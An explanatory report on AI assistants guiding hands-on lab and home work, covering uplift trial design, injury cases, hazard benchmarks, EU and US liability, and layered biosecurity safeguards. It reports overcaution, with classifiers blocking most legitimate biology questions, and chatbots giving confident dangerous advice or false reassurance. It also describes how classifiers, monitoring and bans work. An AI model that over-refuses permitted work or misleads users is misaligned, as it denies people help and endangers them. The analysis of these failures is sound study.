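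The abstract of a RAND-led paper, reproduced in Signature Science (2026), describes uplift studies as comparing AI with a "status quo". In late 2026, the status quo includes posting on forums and asking friends, but Active Site's trial blocked both. Allowing them in every arm would make the comparison more realistic.

The main task should be a harmless laboratory procedure that takes three or four days. A pilot should confirm that about 30 percent of the internet group can complete it, which would put its difficulty between that of the Los Alamos task and Active Site's full sequence. A random half of each arm would also receive a correct written plan. If most people with the plan succeed, the obstacle was bad advice, and if most still fail, it was the bench work. A second task could be wiring an unpowered practice board, which would safely test whether the findings extend beyond biology.

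Judges who don't know which group each participant was in would decide who passed, and the researchers would register in advance that the main comparison is live camera against text and photographs. Experts would also review the recordings and mark whether each correction was right and whether the participant followed it. Their counts would replace the invented numbers in the 20-step example. The researchers should also count near misses and injuries.

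METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that would matter for policy. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 45 percent, with the usual 5 percent cut-off, a trial needs about 215 people in each arm being compared. The expert arm could have 60, enough to detect a gain of 30 points. With three arms of 215, the total is 705 people. Detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent who finished Active Site's core tasks would take about 425 people per arm, which is another reason to choose an easier task.

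Trials with trained people need a different design, because a student and a professor differ too much for small groups to be well balanced. Each person could do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and be compared with themselves.

At eight four-hour sessions each, 705 novices would need about 5,600 sessions, slightly fewer than the nearly 6,000 that Active Site scheduled for its 153 participants. It would be harder to recruit the novices and find enough experts to staff the fourth arm and review the recordings.

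## How can mistaken guidance hurt an honest user?

None of the trials with novices compared injuries between people with and without AI help. The evidence on accidents comes from one medical case report, several lawsuits, a few anecdotes, and tests of whether models recognise hazards. The cases mostly concern diet, drugs and plants. There appears to be no published case of an injury during work guided by a live camera assistant, and no well-documented case involving household wiring.

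### Five ways that guidance fails

An assistant can hurt an honest user by leaving out a warning. In the best-documented case, a 60-year-old man ate a bromide salt in place of table salt for three months, then went to an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations. Doctors diagnosed bromism, a slow poisoning by bromide, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. According to the published case report, abridged in the AI Incident Database, he had studied nutrition in college, wanted to remove chloride from his diet, and had consulted ChatGPT before buying the salt online.

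The poisoning is confirmed, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain because, as The Jerusalem Post notes, the doctors never saw the conversation. They asked ChatGPT a question of their own, and Soap Central, an entertainment site, quotes their findings. ChatGPT included bromide in its reply and mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. A chemist and a man planning his meals might type the same question, so asking about its purpose would probably have protected the patient better than giving him more chemical information.

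An assistant can also miss a hazard that is visible in the picture. Главком's *Жінка ледь не померла після поради, отриманої від ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian news report, retells a YouTuber's story about a friend who photographed a plant in her garden. ChatGPT identified it as carrot leaves. When she asked whether it was poison hemlock, ChatGPT repeatedly told her it wasn't, partly because the plant supposedly lacked hemlock's smooth, purple-spotted stems, although her photograph apparently showed them.

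Nobody was hurt, and the story rests on a social-media post. The same pictures, pasted into a new ChatGPT conversation, immediately produced the right answer. The model could evidently recognise the plant, so its first mistake may have influenced its later replies in the original conversation. An assistant that keeps a record of a long session could likewise keep repeating an early mistake.

A lawsuit over the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, alleges that ChatGPT confidently gave him false instructions. His parents claim that it encouraged him to take a prescription sedative for nausea caused by a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and that the two substances and alcohol killed him, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). The complaint says the chatbot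 "actively recommended" the mixture on the day he died, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). These allegations are not court findings.

The same failure appears in a test question whose answer is not in dispute. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of four pairs of substances would be more poisonous together than the sum of their separate effects. It chose two that it described as liver poisons, reasoning that similar poisons must strengthen each other. The effects of that pair only add up, but a student would have had no reason to doubt the tidy explanation.

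Advice can be correct but apply to the wrong object. Digital Trends' *My friend has cancer. I saw her ask ChatGPT for medical advice* describes a cancer patient who photographed a half-legible painkiller packet and tried to ask whether she could take two pills. Her translation into Hindi came out as a question about "both medicines". ChatGPT brought in a different painkiller from an earlier conversation and warned her against combining the two. The warning was accurate, and she was also told to take only one pill, so the mix-up did no obvious harm. A similar mix-up with equipment could do more harm, because instructions for one model of heater can be dangerous on another that looks much like it.

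Finally, the right advice can come too late. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT replies that he claims kept him from seeking treatment, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News (*ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment*, 2026). Agarwal (2026), in *A Florida pastor asked ChatGPT if he was okay*, writes that ChatGPT dismissed his symptoms as harmless for weeks before he had a near-fatal blood clot, and that doctors blame the advice. This is also an allegation, and to establish the cause, a court would have to decide what ChatGPT told him and whether he would otherwise have gone to a doctor in time. At a workbench, a delay of a few seconds can make advice useless, for example when a warning about a hot surface arrives after someone has touched it.

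### How well models recognise hazards

Zhou and colleagues' LabSafety Bench is the broadest test of whether models can identify what is dangerous in a laboratory. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with an image, and 404 written scenarios. For each scenario, a model must list the hazards and, in a separate task, predict the consequences of particular unsafe actions. The team tested 19 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

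GPT-4o answered up to 86.55 percent of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85 percent for predicting consequences. But the best model at identifying hazards, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 67.85 percent. The models were better at predicting the result of an unsafe action that someone had pointed out to them than at noticing problems themselves, which is the ability a live assistant needs more.

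Models also missed some types of hazard more often than others. On average, they covered about 70 percent of the most common hazards, but only 53 percent of the problems caused by someone working improperly. Even the best models were weaker on electricity, radiation, physical hazards and the use of equipment. In one scenario, students heat flammable liquids in open containers. GPT-4o warned about fire several times, but did not mention burns from the hot containers or the harm from breathing the vapour.

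GPT-4o-mini ranked first at naming hazards partly because it wrote longer lists, which are more likely to include whatever is in the answer key. When Zhou and colleagues made every model name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. An assistant speaking to someone whose hands are full has time for only one or two warnings, so naming the most important hazards first matters more than naming many. Getting priorities wrong was also the most common cause of the mistakes the team found in the models' reasoning on the multiple-choice questions.

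GPT-4o had also helped draft the questions and scenarios, which human experts then checked. That may have given it an advantage over models from other companies.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 164 tasks set up in a real laboratory at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood (a ventilated cabinet), and filmed with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. Models had to find what was unsafe, explain the danger, plan what to do and place each task in one of four risk levels. The third level requires the robot to stop and alert a person, and the fourth requires it to refuse the task. The last column of the table shows how often a model rated a task from those two levels as less dangerous than it was.

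| Percent | Multiple-choice questions | Overall safety score | Serious risks underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.2 | 51.2 | 26.5 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

Of the models in the table, OpenAI's o3 had the best multiple-choice score but underestimated serious risks most often, so a developer can't rely on a multiple-choice test to show that an assistant will stop someone in time. The overall score is harder to interpret because it averages several measures, some of which compare a model's list of hazards with the annotators' list. A sensible answer that divides up the hazards differently would lose marks. The people in the first row were trained annotators, who may have shared the conventions behind the answer key. Still, the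 gap between 5.5 percent and 22.9 percent is too large to be explained this way.

Sun and colleagues also varied the cameras for two of the models. Close views from the wrists were more useful than distant ones for judging fine hazards, and sharper images helped models recognise warning symbols and glassware. Models tended to focus on solid, high-contrast objects and overlook transparent containers. A phone leaning against a wall at the far end of the bench would have most of these disadvantages.

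The models seem to have more trouble seeing a hazard than knowing that it is one. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) made a set of synthetic images called LabHazVision because staging real hazards would be unsafe. They turned scenarios from LabSafety Bench into short structured descriptions of objects and their arrangement, then used an image generator to draw the scenes. After checks, they kept 1,207 images of 362 scenarios, of which 37.4 percent showed a hazard.

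Seven models were tested on deciding whether a scene was hazardous, once from a picture alone and once from a written description alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 with the picture and 0.94 with the description. The scores were 0.86 and 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.61 and 0.92 for Mistral Medium 3, and 0.68 and 0.93 for the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B.

Gemini 3 Pro's lead on pictures may be exaggerated, because the researchers also used it to decide which generated images matched their descriptions. They discarded the rest, so pictures that Gemini 3 Pro misread were more likely to be left out of the test. They acknowledge that the filter rejected some valid but difficult images, including one of torn gloves.

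They also collected 21 real photographs, 13 of them showing a hazard. Three models small enough that they might run on a phone each found only one of the 13. After the team trained them to describe the objects in a scene before judging it, the best model found seven and raised no false alarms on the eight safe photographs. The set is tiny, but the result shows that training on synthetic images can carry over to real ones. The best model still missed six hazards in simple pictures.

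None of these three hazard tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. These models would probably improve on the scores above, because they did well at spotting mistakes in Zheng and colleagues' simulated kitchen when delay didn't count. But a mistake in that kitchen was a departure from a known recipe, and no instruction mentions many of the hazards in real work. The three hazard tests also use still images or text, so they don't show whether a model would notice a danger that develops over a minute of work.

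### Why people follow bad advice

A wrong instruction injures only someone who follows it. Researchers have measured how readily people do so, though not yet with live camera assistants. For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving by the marked door they had come in through. Half had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier. Some may have guessed that a university experiment wouldn't put them in real danger.

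Experience only partly protects people from wrong guidance, even when they can examine the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent.

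Even a good assistant can cause harm if users trust it too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people are about to touch a wire and the power is still on for 100 of them. Without an assistant, 95 percent test the wire first, so five people touch a live one. Now suppose each person has an assistant, which warns 90 of the 100 in time but tells the other ten that the wire is safe. If those ten are as careful as before, an average of 0.5 people will touch a live wire. If they trust the assistant and only 40 percent of them test the wire, six will touch it, one more than without the assistant. In this example, the assistant does more harm than good if fewer than half of the people it wrongly reassures test the wire.

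How much people trust these systems in practice is less clear. Zhou and colleagues surveyed graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame and found that more than 10 percent regularly used language models for the design and details of experiments. More than 30 percent rated their trust in the suggestions at three or more out of five. The survey measured attitudes, and a person who reports moderate trust may still check everything that matters. The Nelson complaint alleges stronger trust. When Nelson's mother questioned ChatGPT's reliability, he told her that it had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right", according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026).

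A fluent voice and a camera could plausibly increase this trust. A spoken answer leaves nothing on the screen to reread, and the voice sounds equally fluent whether the model has good evidence or none. The camera can make the assistant seem to have looked closely, as ChatGPT did in the hemlock story when it backed up its answer with details of the leaves. Someone who hears an accurate description of their own workbench will naturally believe the next sentence too. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give people the same wrong instruction as text, as speech, and as speech that also describes what is in front of them.

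### Designs that might prevent accidents

One approach is to restrict answers to an approved manual. Miura, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a teaching laboratory, described in *Bridging the Experimental Last Mile*. The laboratory uses powder X-ray diffraction, which identifies a material from the pattern X-rays make after passing through its crystals. Students filmed the procedure from their own point of view, and an AI system turned the recordings into a manual. It included details an ordinary manual might omit, such as physical techniques and sounds that confirm a step has worked. The assistant is instructed to answer questions using only passages it retrieves from this manual.

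The system's answers agreed with instructors' expected guidance on questions the manual covered, and it refused other questions. Experts rated its advisory reports 3.25 out of 4 for usefulness and 4 out of 4 for safety. These ratings reflect opinions of the written output and don't measure how often students who used the system made mistakes or were injured. A perfect safety score is also easier to get when a system can refuse anything unfamiliar.

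Zhou and colleagues found that most models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did worse when given retrieved safety documents. They suspect that accurate but general text distracted the models from details of the question. This is compatible with Miura and colleagues' findings, since their assistant could decline to answer and used a manual for one procedure in one room, which leaves less irrelevant text to retrieve. Together, the studies suggest that adding a library of safety documents to a general chatbot is no substitute for writing a good local manual.

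An assistant strictly limited to what its manual covers would be unable to warn anyone about a fraying cable next to the machine if the manual doesn't mention cables. A safer rule would limit what the assistant may tell people to do, but let it warn them about anything. A person also needs to check the manual, because a system that learns from recordings of students can learn their bad habits.

Another approach is for the assistant to stop at dangerous steps until a person confirms that it is safe to continue. LABSHIELD's third risk level works like this, but it depends on the model recognising the danger, and Gemini 3 Pro underestimated serious risks 22.9 percent of the time. Writing the stops into the procedure beforehand would be more reliable, because the assistant would then always pause before the user touches a wire, whatever the camera shows. Asking "What does the tester read?" is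 also better than asking "Is the power off?", because people who have already answered "yes" five times will probably say it a sixth time without looking. There seems to be no published experiment on whether such stops reduce accidents with AI guidance.

There is better evidence for stating uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The participants were reading at a screen with time to think. Someone doing physical work would get more use from a statement of doubt that said what the camera can't show and how to check it. The statement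 also has to come at the right moments, and models that underestimate serious risks may give confident answers when expressing doubt matters most.

The last resort is to refer the user to someone who can take over. In a teaching laboratory that person is the supervisor, and Miura and colleagues present their assistant as support for human supervision, not a replacement. But in large classes like those at Imperial College London, an assistant that referred every doubt to the instructor would recreate the queue it was meant to shorten. It therefore has to refer selectively, which again depends on recognising serious risks. At home there may be no supervisor, so the assistant has to refer the user to an electrician, a poisons helpline or an ambulance, and tell them to stop work in the meantime. According to the pastor's lawsuit, weeks of reassurance took the place of such a referral.

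### Who is liable for an injury

When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromism case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service, which tell users not to rely on its output alone. Such terms will soon give companies less protection in the European Union. The new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

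Under the directive, the injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These powers could matter a great deal in cases like the bromism one, where only the patient and the company could have known what ChatGPT had told him. They help less if the company never kept the video. A firm that builds another company's model into its glasses can be liable alongside the model's developer. Compensation can fall if the user was also at fault. Free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

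It is still unclear whether bad advice counts as a defect. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view under the old rules in 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone. A column had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that an assistant's wrong instruction is also just information. The injured user could reply that the assistant, unlike a newspaper, monitors the user's work, and that software sold to supervise a task is defective if it fails to detect an obvious danger. The user's argument seems stronger for a live camera assistant than for a chatbot, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

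A live camera assistant has something in common with both books and aeronautical charts, which American courts have treated differently under product liability law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms they had picked. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

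No US trial appears to have ended with an AI developer held liable for a physical injury caused by its model's instructions. The nearest ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), came in a case about a teenager's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design had caused the death.

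That distinction affects how lawyers frame their claims. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that Nelson's parents call ChatGPT a "defective product" and say it at first refused to answer his questions about drugs. If a court follows the reasoning in *Garcia*, their case will be stronger if they can show a fault in OpenAI's design, such as safeguards that failed over time, than if they rely on one false sentence. For a live camera assistant, the equivalent evidence would be the lack of a required stop before a dangerous step, or test results showing that the developer knew how often its model overlooked hazards.

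## Which safeguards limit dangerous step-by-step help, and what do they cost?

Warnings and compulsory stops protect people who want to work safely, but someone who means harm will ignore them. Developers therefore also rely on safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. The strongest safeguards cover biological and chemical weapons. Much of their burden falls on scientists and students whose honest questions resemble dangerous ones.

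### One request through the layers

Someone might point a phone at a flask of cloudy liquid and ask, "Does this look ready for the next step?" They could ask the same question whether the flask held yeast in a school laboratory or something they should not be growing.

The provider's usage policy forbids making weapons with the model's help, whether the user types, speaks or films. The policy defines what staff and automated systems should look for and gives the company grounds to close an account, but it can't detect violations by itself.

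Developers may be able to add some protection before a model is trained by removing hazardous documents from the training data, so that the model never learns what is in them. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but considers it unclear how precise or effective the technique is in practice. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data of small models. The models then resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material, though they could still use such information if the conversation contained it. Filtering has a more basic limit in the case of the flask, because judging whether a culture has grown is ordinary teaching material. Removing it would make the model much less useful to biology students.

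Developers can train a model to decline dangerous requests by giving it examples of what to turn down. This refusal training suits camera work because the model can consider the user's words, the picture and the earlier conversation when it decides, so a label on a flask could change its answer. But if the model misreads the label, it can fail to refuse and also give wrong advice.

Instead of refusing, the model may give a general answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for being as helpful as the safety policy allows and penalised it for unsafe content, rather than training it to either comply or refuse. Asked about the flask, such a model might explain that cloudiness often means growth and suggest asking a supervisor. This compromise is sensible in principle, but it can leave an honest beginner at the bench without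 the judgement they need about this particular flask.

Classifiers check the exchange from outside the assistant model. Anthropic builds its own from versions of Claude instructed or trained for the purpose, and can run several during one conversation, each looking for a different kind of harm. An input classifier examines the question and an output classifier examines the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had the output classifier score a reply while the model was still writing it, so that the system could stop the reply partway. A user whose question is flagged may still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier in Claude Fable 5 flags a biology question, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers it instead.

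Automated systems and staff can also review whole conversations afterwards. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed this offline monitoring alongside real-time classifiers, access controls, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, threat intelligence and rapid repairs. A reviewer can connect a flask shown on Monday with a question asked on Thursday, which a check on a single reply can't do. This requires the company to keep the data. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default retention period of 30 days for its Mythos models, and describes a planned alternative that would run the monitoring on records in the customer's own systems. With live video, the value of a review depends largely on what the company stores. If it kept only a transcript, a reviewer of the flask session would read "Does this look ready?" and "Yes" without being able to see the flask.

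The last safeguard is the account ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the researchers meant harm, but it closed their accounts because they had combined sensitive work with attempts to hide their location and purpose. One had asked for help with a grant proposal on altering a virus, which can be legitimate research. These were trained people, so the cases are weak evidence about novices, but they show that a company can act on a pattern of behaviour when no single request would justify a ban.

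These safeguards work only when they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The company disclosed the lapse in its risk report.

Developers say little about whether their safeguard layers cover pictures, speech and live video. Anthropic (2026) lists text, dictated speech and images as inputs for its current Claude models, but not video. Its account of Fable 5's biology classifiers discusses queries and outputs but doesn't mention images. One image check Anthropic describes compares uploads with a database of known child abuse material, but such matching can't recognise a flask that hasn't been photographed before.

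OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says the company checked spoken conversations by running a text classifier on transcripts of both sides. The moderation tool OpenAI released to developers in September 2024 accepted images but checked them only for violence, self-harm and sexual content. Its category for instructions in illegal acts covered only text. Both descriptions date from 2024, and OpenAI's current monitors may do more. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear not to have published any account of a biology classifier that examines live video.

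### Where the capability thresholds stood in late 2026

Companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards, so not every model gets the full set of protections.

| Threshold | Ability | Position in late 2026 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons | OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as High | Safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security |
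| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make known weapons | Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1 as CB-1 | Real-time classifiers and the other measures in its 2025 report |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitutes for the rare expertise needed to develop new weapons | Anthropic judges that no released model has reached it | Anthropic already restricts biology research on its strongest general models |
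| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Significantly helps attackers with limited resources cause mass casualties | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached an early-warning level in August 2025; Gemini 4 Argon's status is unclear | A formal safety review before release, and tighter security |

OpenAI's High, Anthropic's CB-1 and Google's CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) level 1 all concern people who lack specialist skill, so the best evidence for them would come from physical trials with 2026 models. Nobody has published such trials yet. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, and applies the safeguards anyway. That is a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but it burdens honest users with safeguards against an ability nobody has confirmed.

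Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all count as CB-1, but their filters differ in strictness. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower set that Anthropic designed for Opus 5, which aims to block help with weapons. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have a broader set that also limits dual-use research. Anthropic explains the difference by the models' ability in advanced research, where it rates Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 well below Opus 5.5.

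CB-2 is harder still to judge. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, and the blogger thezvi agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He quotes results from an exercise that gave people 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 people in one scenario said they couldn't have finished in time on their own. Yet no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He complains that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the previous model's assessment, notes that the judgement depends heavily on exercises with people, which are slow to repeat.

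Legislators have mostly left the choice of safeguards to companies. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks they must assess. In California, a law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with such weapons, and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Anthropic published a compliance framework covering chemical and biological threats in December 2025.

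Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order lets companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but by September the White House had not published the standards it uses. None of these rules specifies what share of harmful requests a safeguard must catch, and none has provisions specific to live video.

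### Why guidance through a camera is hard to police

Harmless and dangerous projects share most laboratory steps, such as measuring, warming, filtering and storing, so a provider may receive a dangerous project as a series of questions that each seem innocent. People also rarely explain their purpose while they work. They ask "How long do I leave it?" without saying why they want to know. Asking about the purpose would probably have helped the man who poisoned himself with bromide, but it is less effective against someone prepared to lie.

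In the September cases, Anthropic's investigators couldn't establish intent even though they could examine an account's history. A classifier given one sentence and one frame of video has much less evidence of intent.

The detail that matters, such as a warning symbol or a second container at the edge of the frame, may appear only in the image. A classifier that receives only a transcript would miss it. One that receives the image still has to recognise the detail, and a check that runs on all traffic has to use little compute, so it usually relies on a small model. Without extra training, the small models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested missed almost every hazard in real photographs. Recognising a forbidden project is a different task from finding a frayed cable, but it is unlikely to be easier.

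Each extra check also adds delay. A written answer can wait a few seconds, but live warnings already tend to reach the user too late. A system could speak first and check afterwards, but by then the user would already have heard any unsafe instruction.

An assistant that stops helping abruptly can also endanger an honest user, who may be holding a hot flask. When it refuses to continue during physical work, it should therefore tell the user how to pause safely, such as by putting the flask down and turning off the heat.

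These layers also do nothing to prevent most accidents among honest users. A classifier trained to recognise help with weapons is not designed to catch a wrong answer about a light switch. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards have improved much less outside biology, but that finding concerns malicious requests, not bad advice.

### Ten harmful sessions in ten million

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful use is rare. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million sessions, 10 of which are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. A second check on the flagged sessions then keeps 95 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones.

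| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9.5 | about 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 9 | about 100 |

Only about one in a thousand sessions flagged by the first check is harmful, so banning everyone flagged would be indefensible. Reviewing the sessions by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 800 hours. After the second check, about one in twelve flagged sessions is harmful, and the review takes about nine hours. However, the system with both checks misses about one harmful session in ten, compared with one in twenty for the classifier alone.

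Companies build checks in two stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described a fast classifier that decided whether a conversation concerned biology, followed by a reasoning model that judged whether the content was dangerous. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic's Opus 5 has a cybersecurity detector that monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier.

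The second check helps honest users only if it runs before the system blocks an answer. If the system blocks answers at the first alarm and uses the second check only to decide whom to investigate, all 10,000 users still lose their answer. The two checks must also make different mistakes, and they may not, since a small model and a large one could both misclassify the same cloudy flask. If the second check kept 20 percent of the false alarms instead of 1 percent, 2,000 would remain.

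False alarms add up quickly in live video because one session can involve hundreds of decisions. A ten-minute session at one frame a second has 600 frames. If a classifier judged each frame separately and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them, about 45 percent of harmless sessions would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰). Keeping false alarms to 0.1 percent of sessions would require fewer than two per million frames. The true figure would be lower than 45 percent because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors would cluster, but a false-alarm rate measured on single photographs still can't be applied directly to a live camera. A developer would have to judge longer stretches of work or require several suspicious frames before acting, and either choice would make the system slower to stop real harm.

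### What over-refusal costs scientists and students

The 10,000 honest people in the example would experience over-refusal, in which an assistant declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Published over-refusal rates vary widely depending on what the developer counts.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the model itself refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics. Sharma and colleagues estimated that their classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed by 23.7 percent. The rise in refusals could be much larger for scientific questions, because most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with science. If two requests in a hundred concerned biology and all the extra refusals fell on them, the refusal rate for biology questions would rise by 19 percentage points.

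Results from laboratory tests support the suspicion that scientists fare worse than average. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, with and without credit for refusals, imply that the model's refusal rate ranged from about 4 percent of questions on ProtocolQA to 27 percent on the tacit knowledge test. OpenAI may want some of those refusals, but a trained biologist who asked ordinary troubleshooting questions at this level would quite often get no answer.

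Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a developer deliberately over-refusing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced in June 2026 that the safeguards, which also cover cybersecurity, would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. People with biology questions were affected far more than that average suggests, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers quickly objected when they learned that an older model would answer biology and chemistry questions.

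In August, Anthropic replied that it had known legitimate users would find this frustrating. It argued that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. It also explained why no simple line separates good biology from bad. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

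Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulted outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. At launch, the rules had also blocked a wide range of almost certainly harmless questions as a safety margin. The new version narrowed that margin and cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. It allowed more questions about symptoms, test results and school biology, but still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

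A later version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 had started from the August level, the two reductions together would leave about 9 percent of the original blocks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. Better classifiers can plausibly reduce both kinds of error, but these figures are all relative, so they don't show how many of the remaining blocks hit harmless questions or how many dangerous questions get through.

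Sending a question to a weaker model is less disruptive for the user than a refusal. But if the switch happens halfway through a procedure, a student may be left with an assistant that is worse at spotting mistakes, just when the classifier has judged the work to be sensitive. This matters more in physical work than at a desk. Developers could reduce the problem by letting the stronger model continue to give warnings while the weaker one handles the procedure, but there seems to be no published description of a product that does so.

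### Verified access for professionals

Developers accommodate scientists mainly by checking who they are. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. It offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have contracts with it, after considering their governance, biosafety and security.

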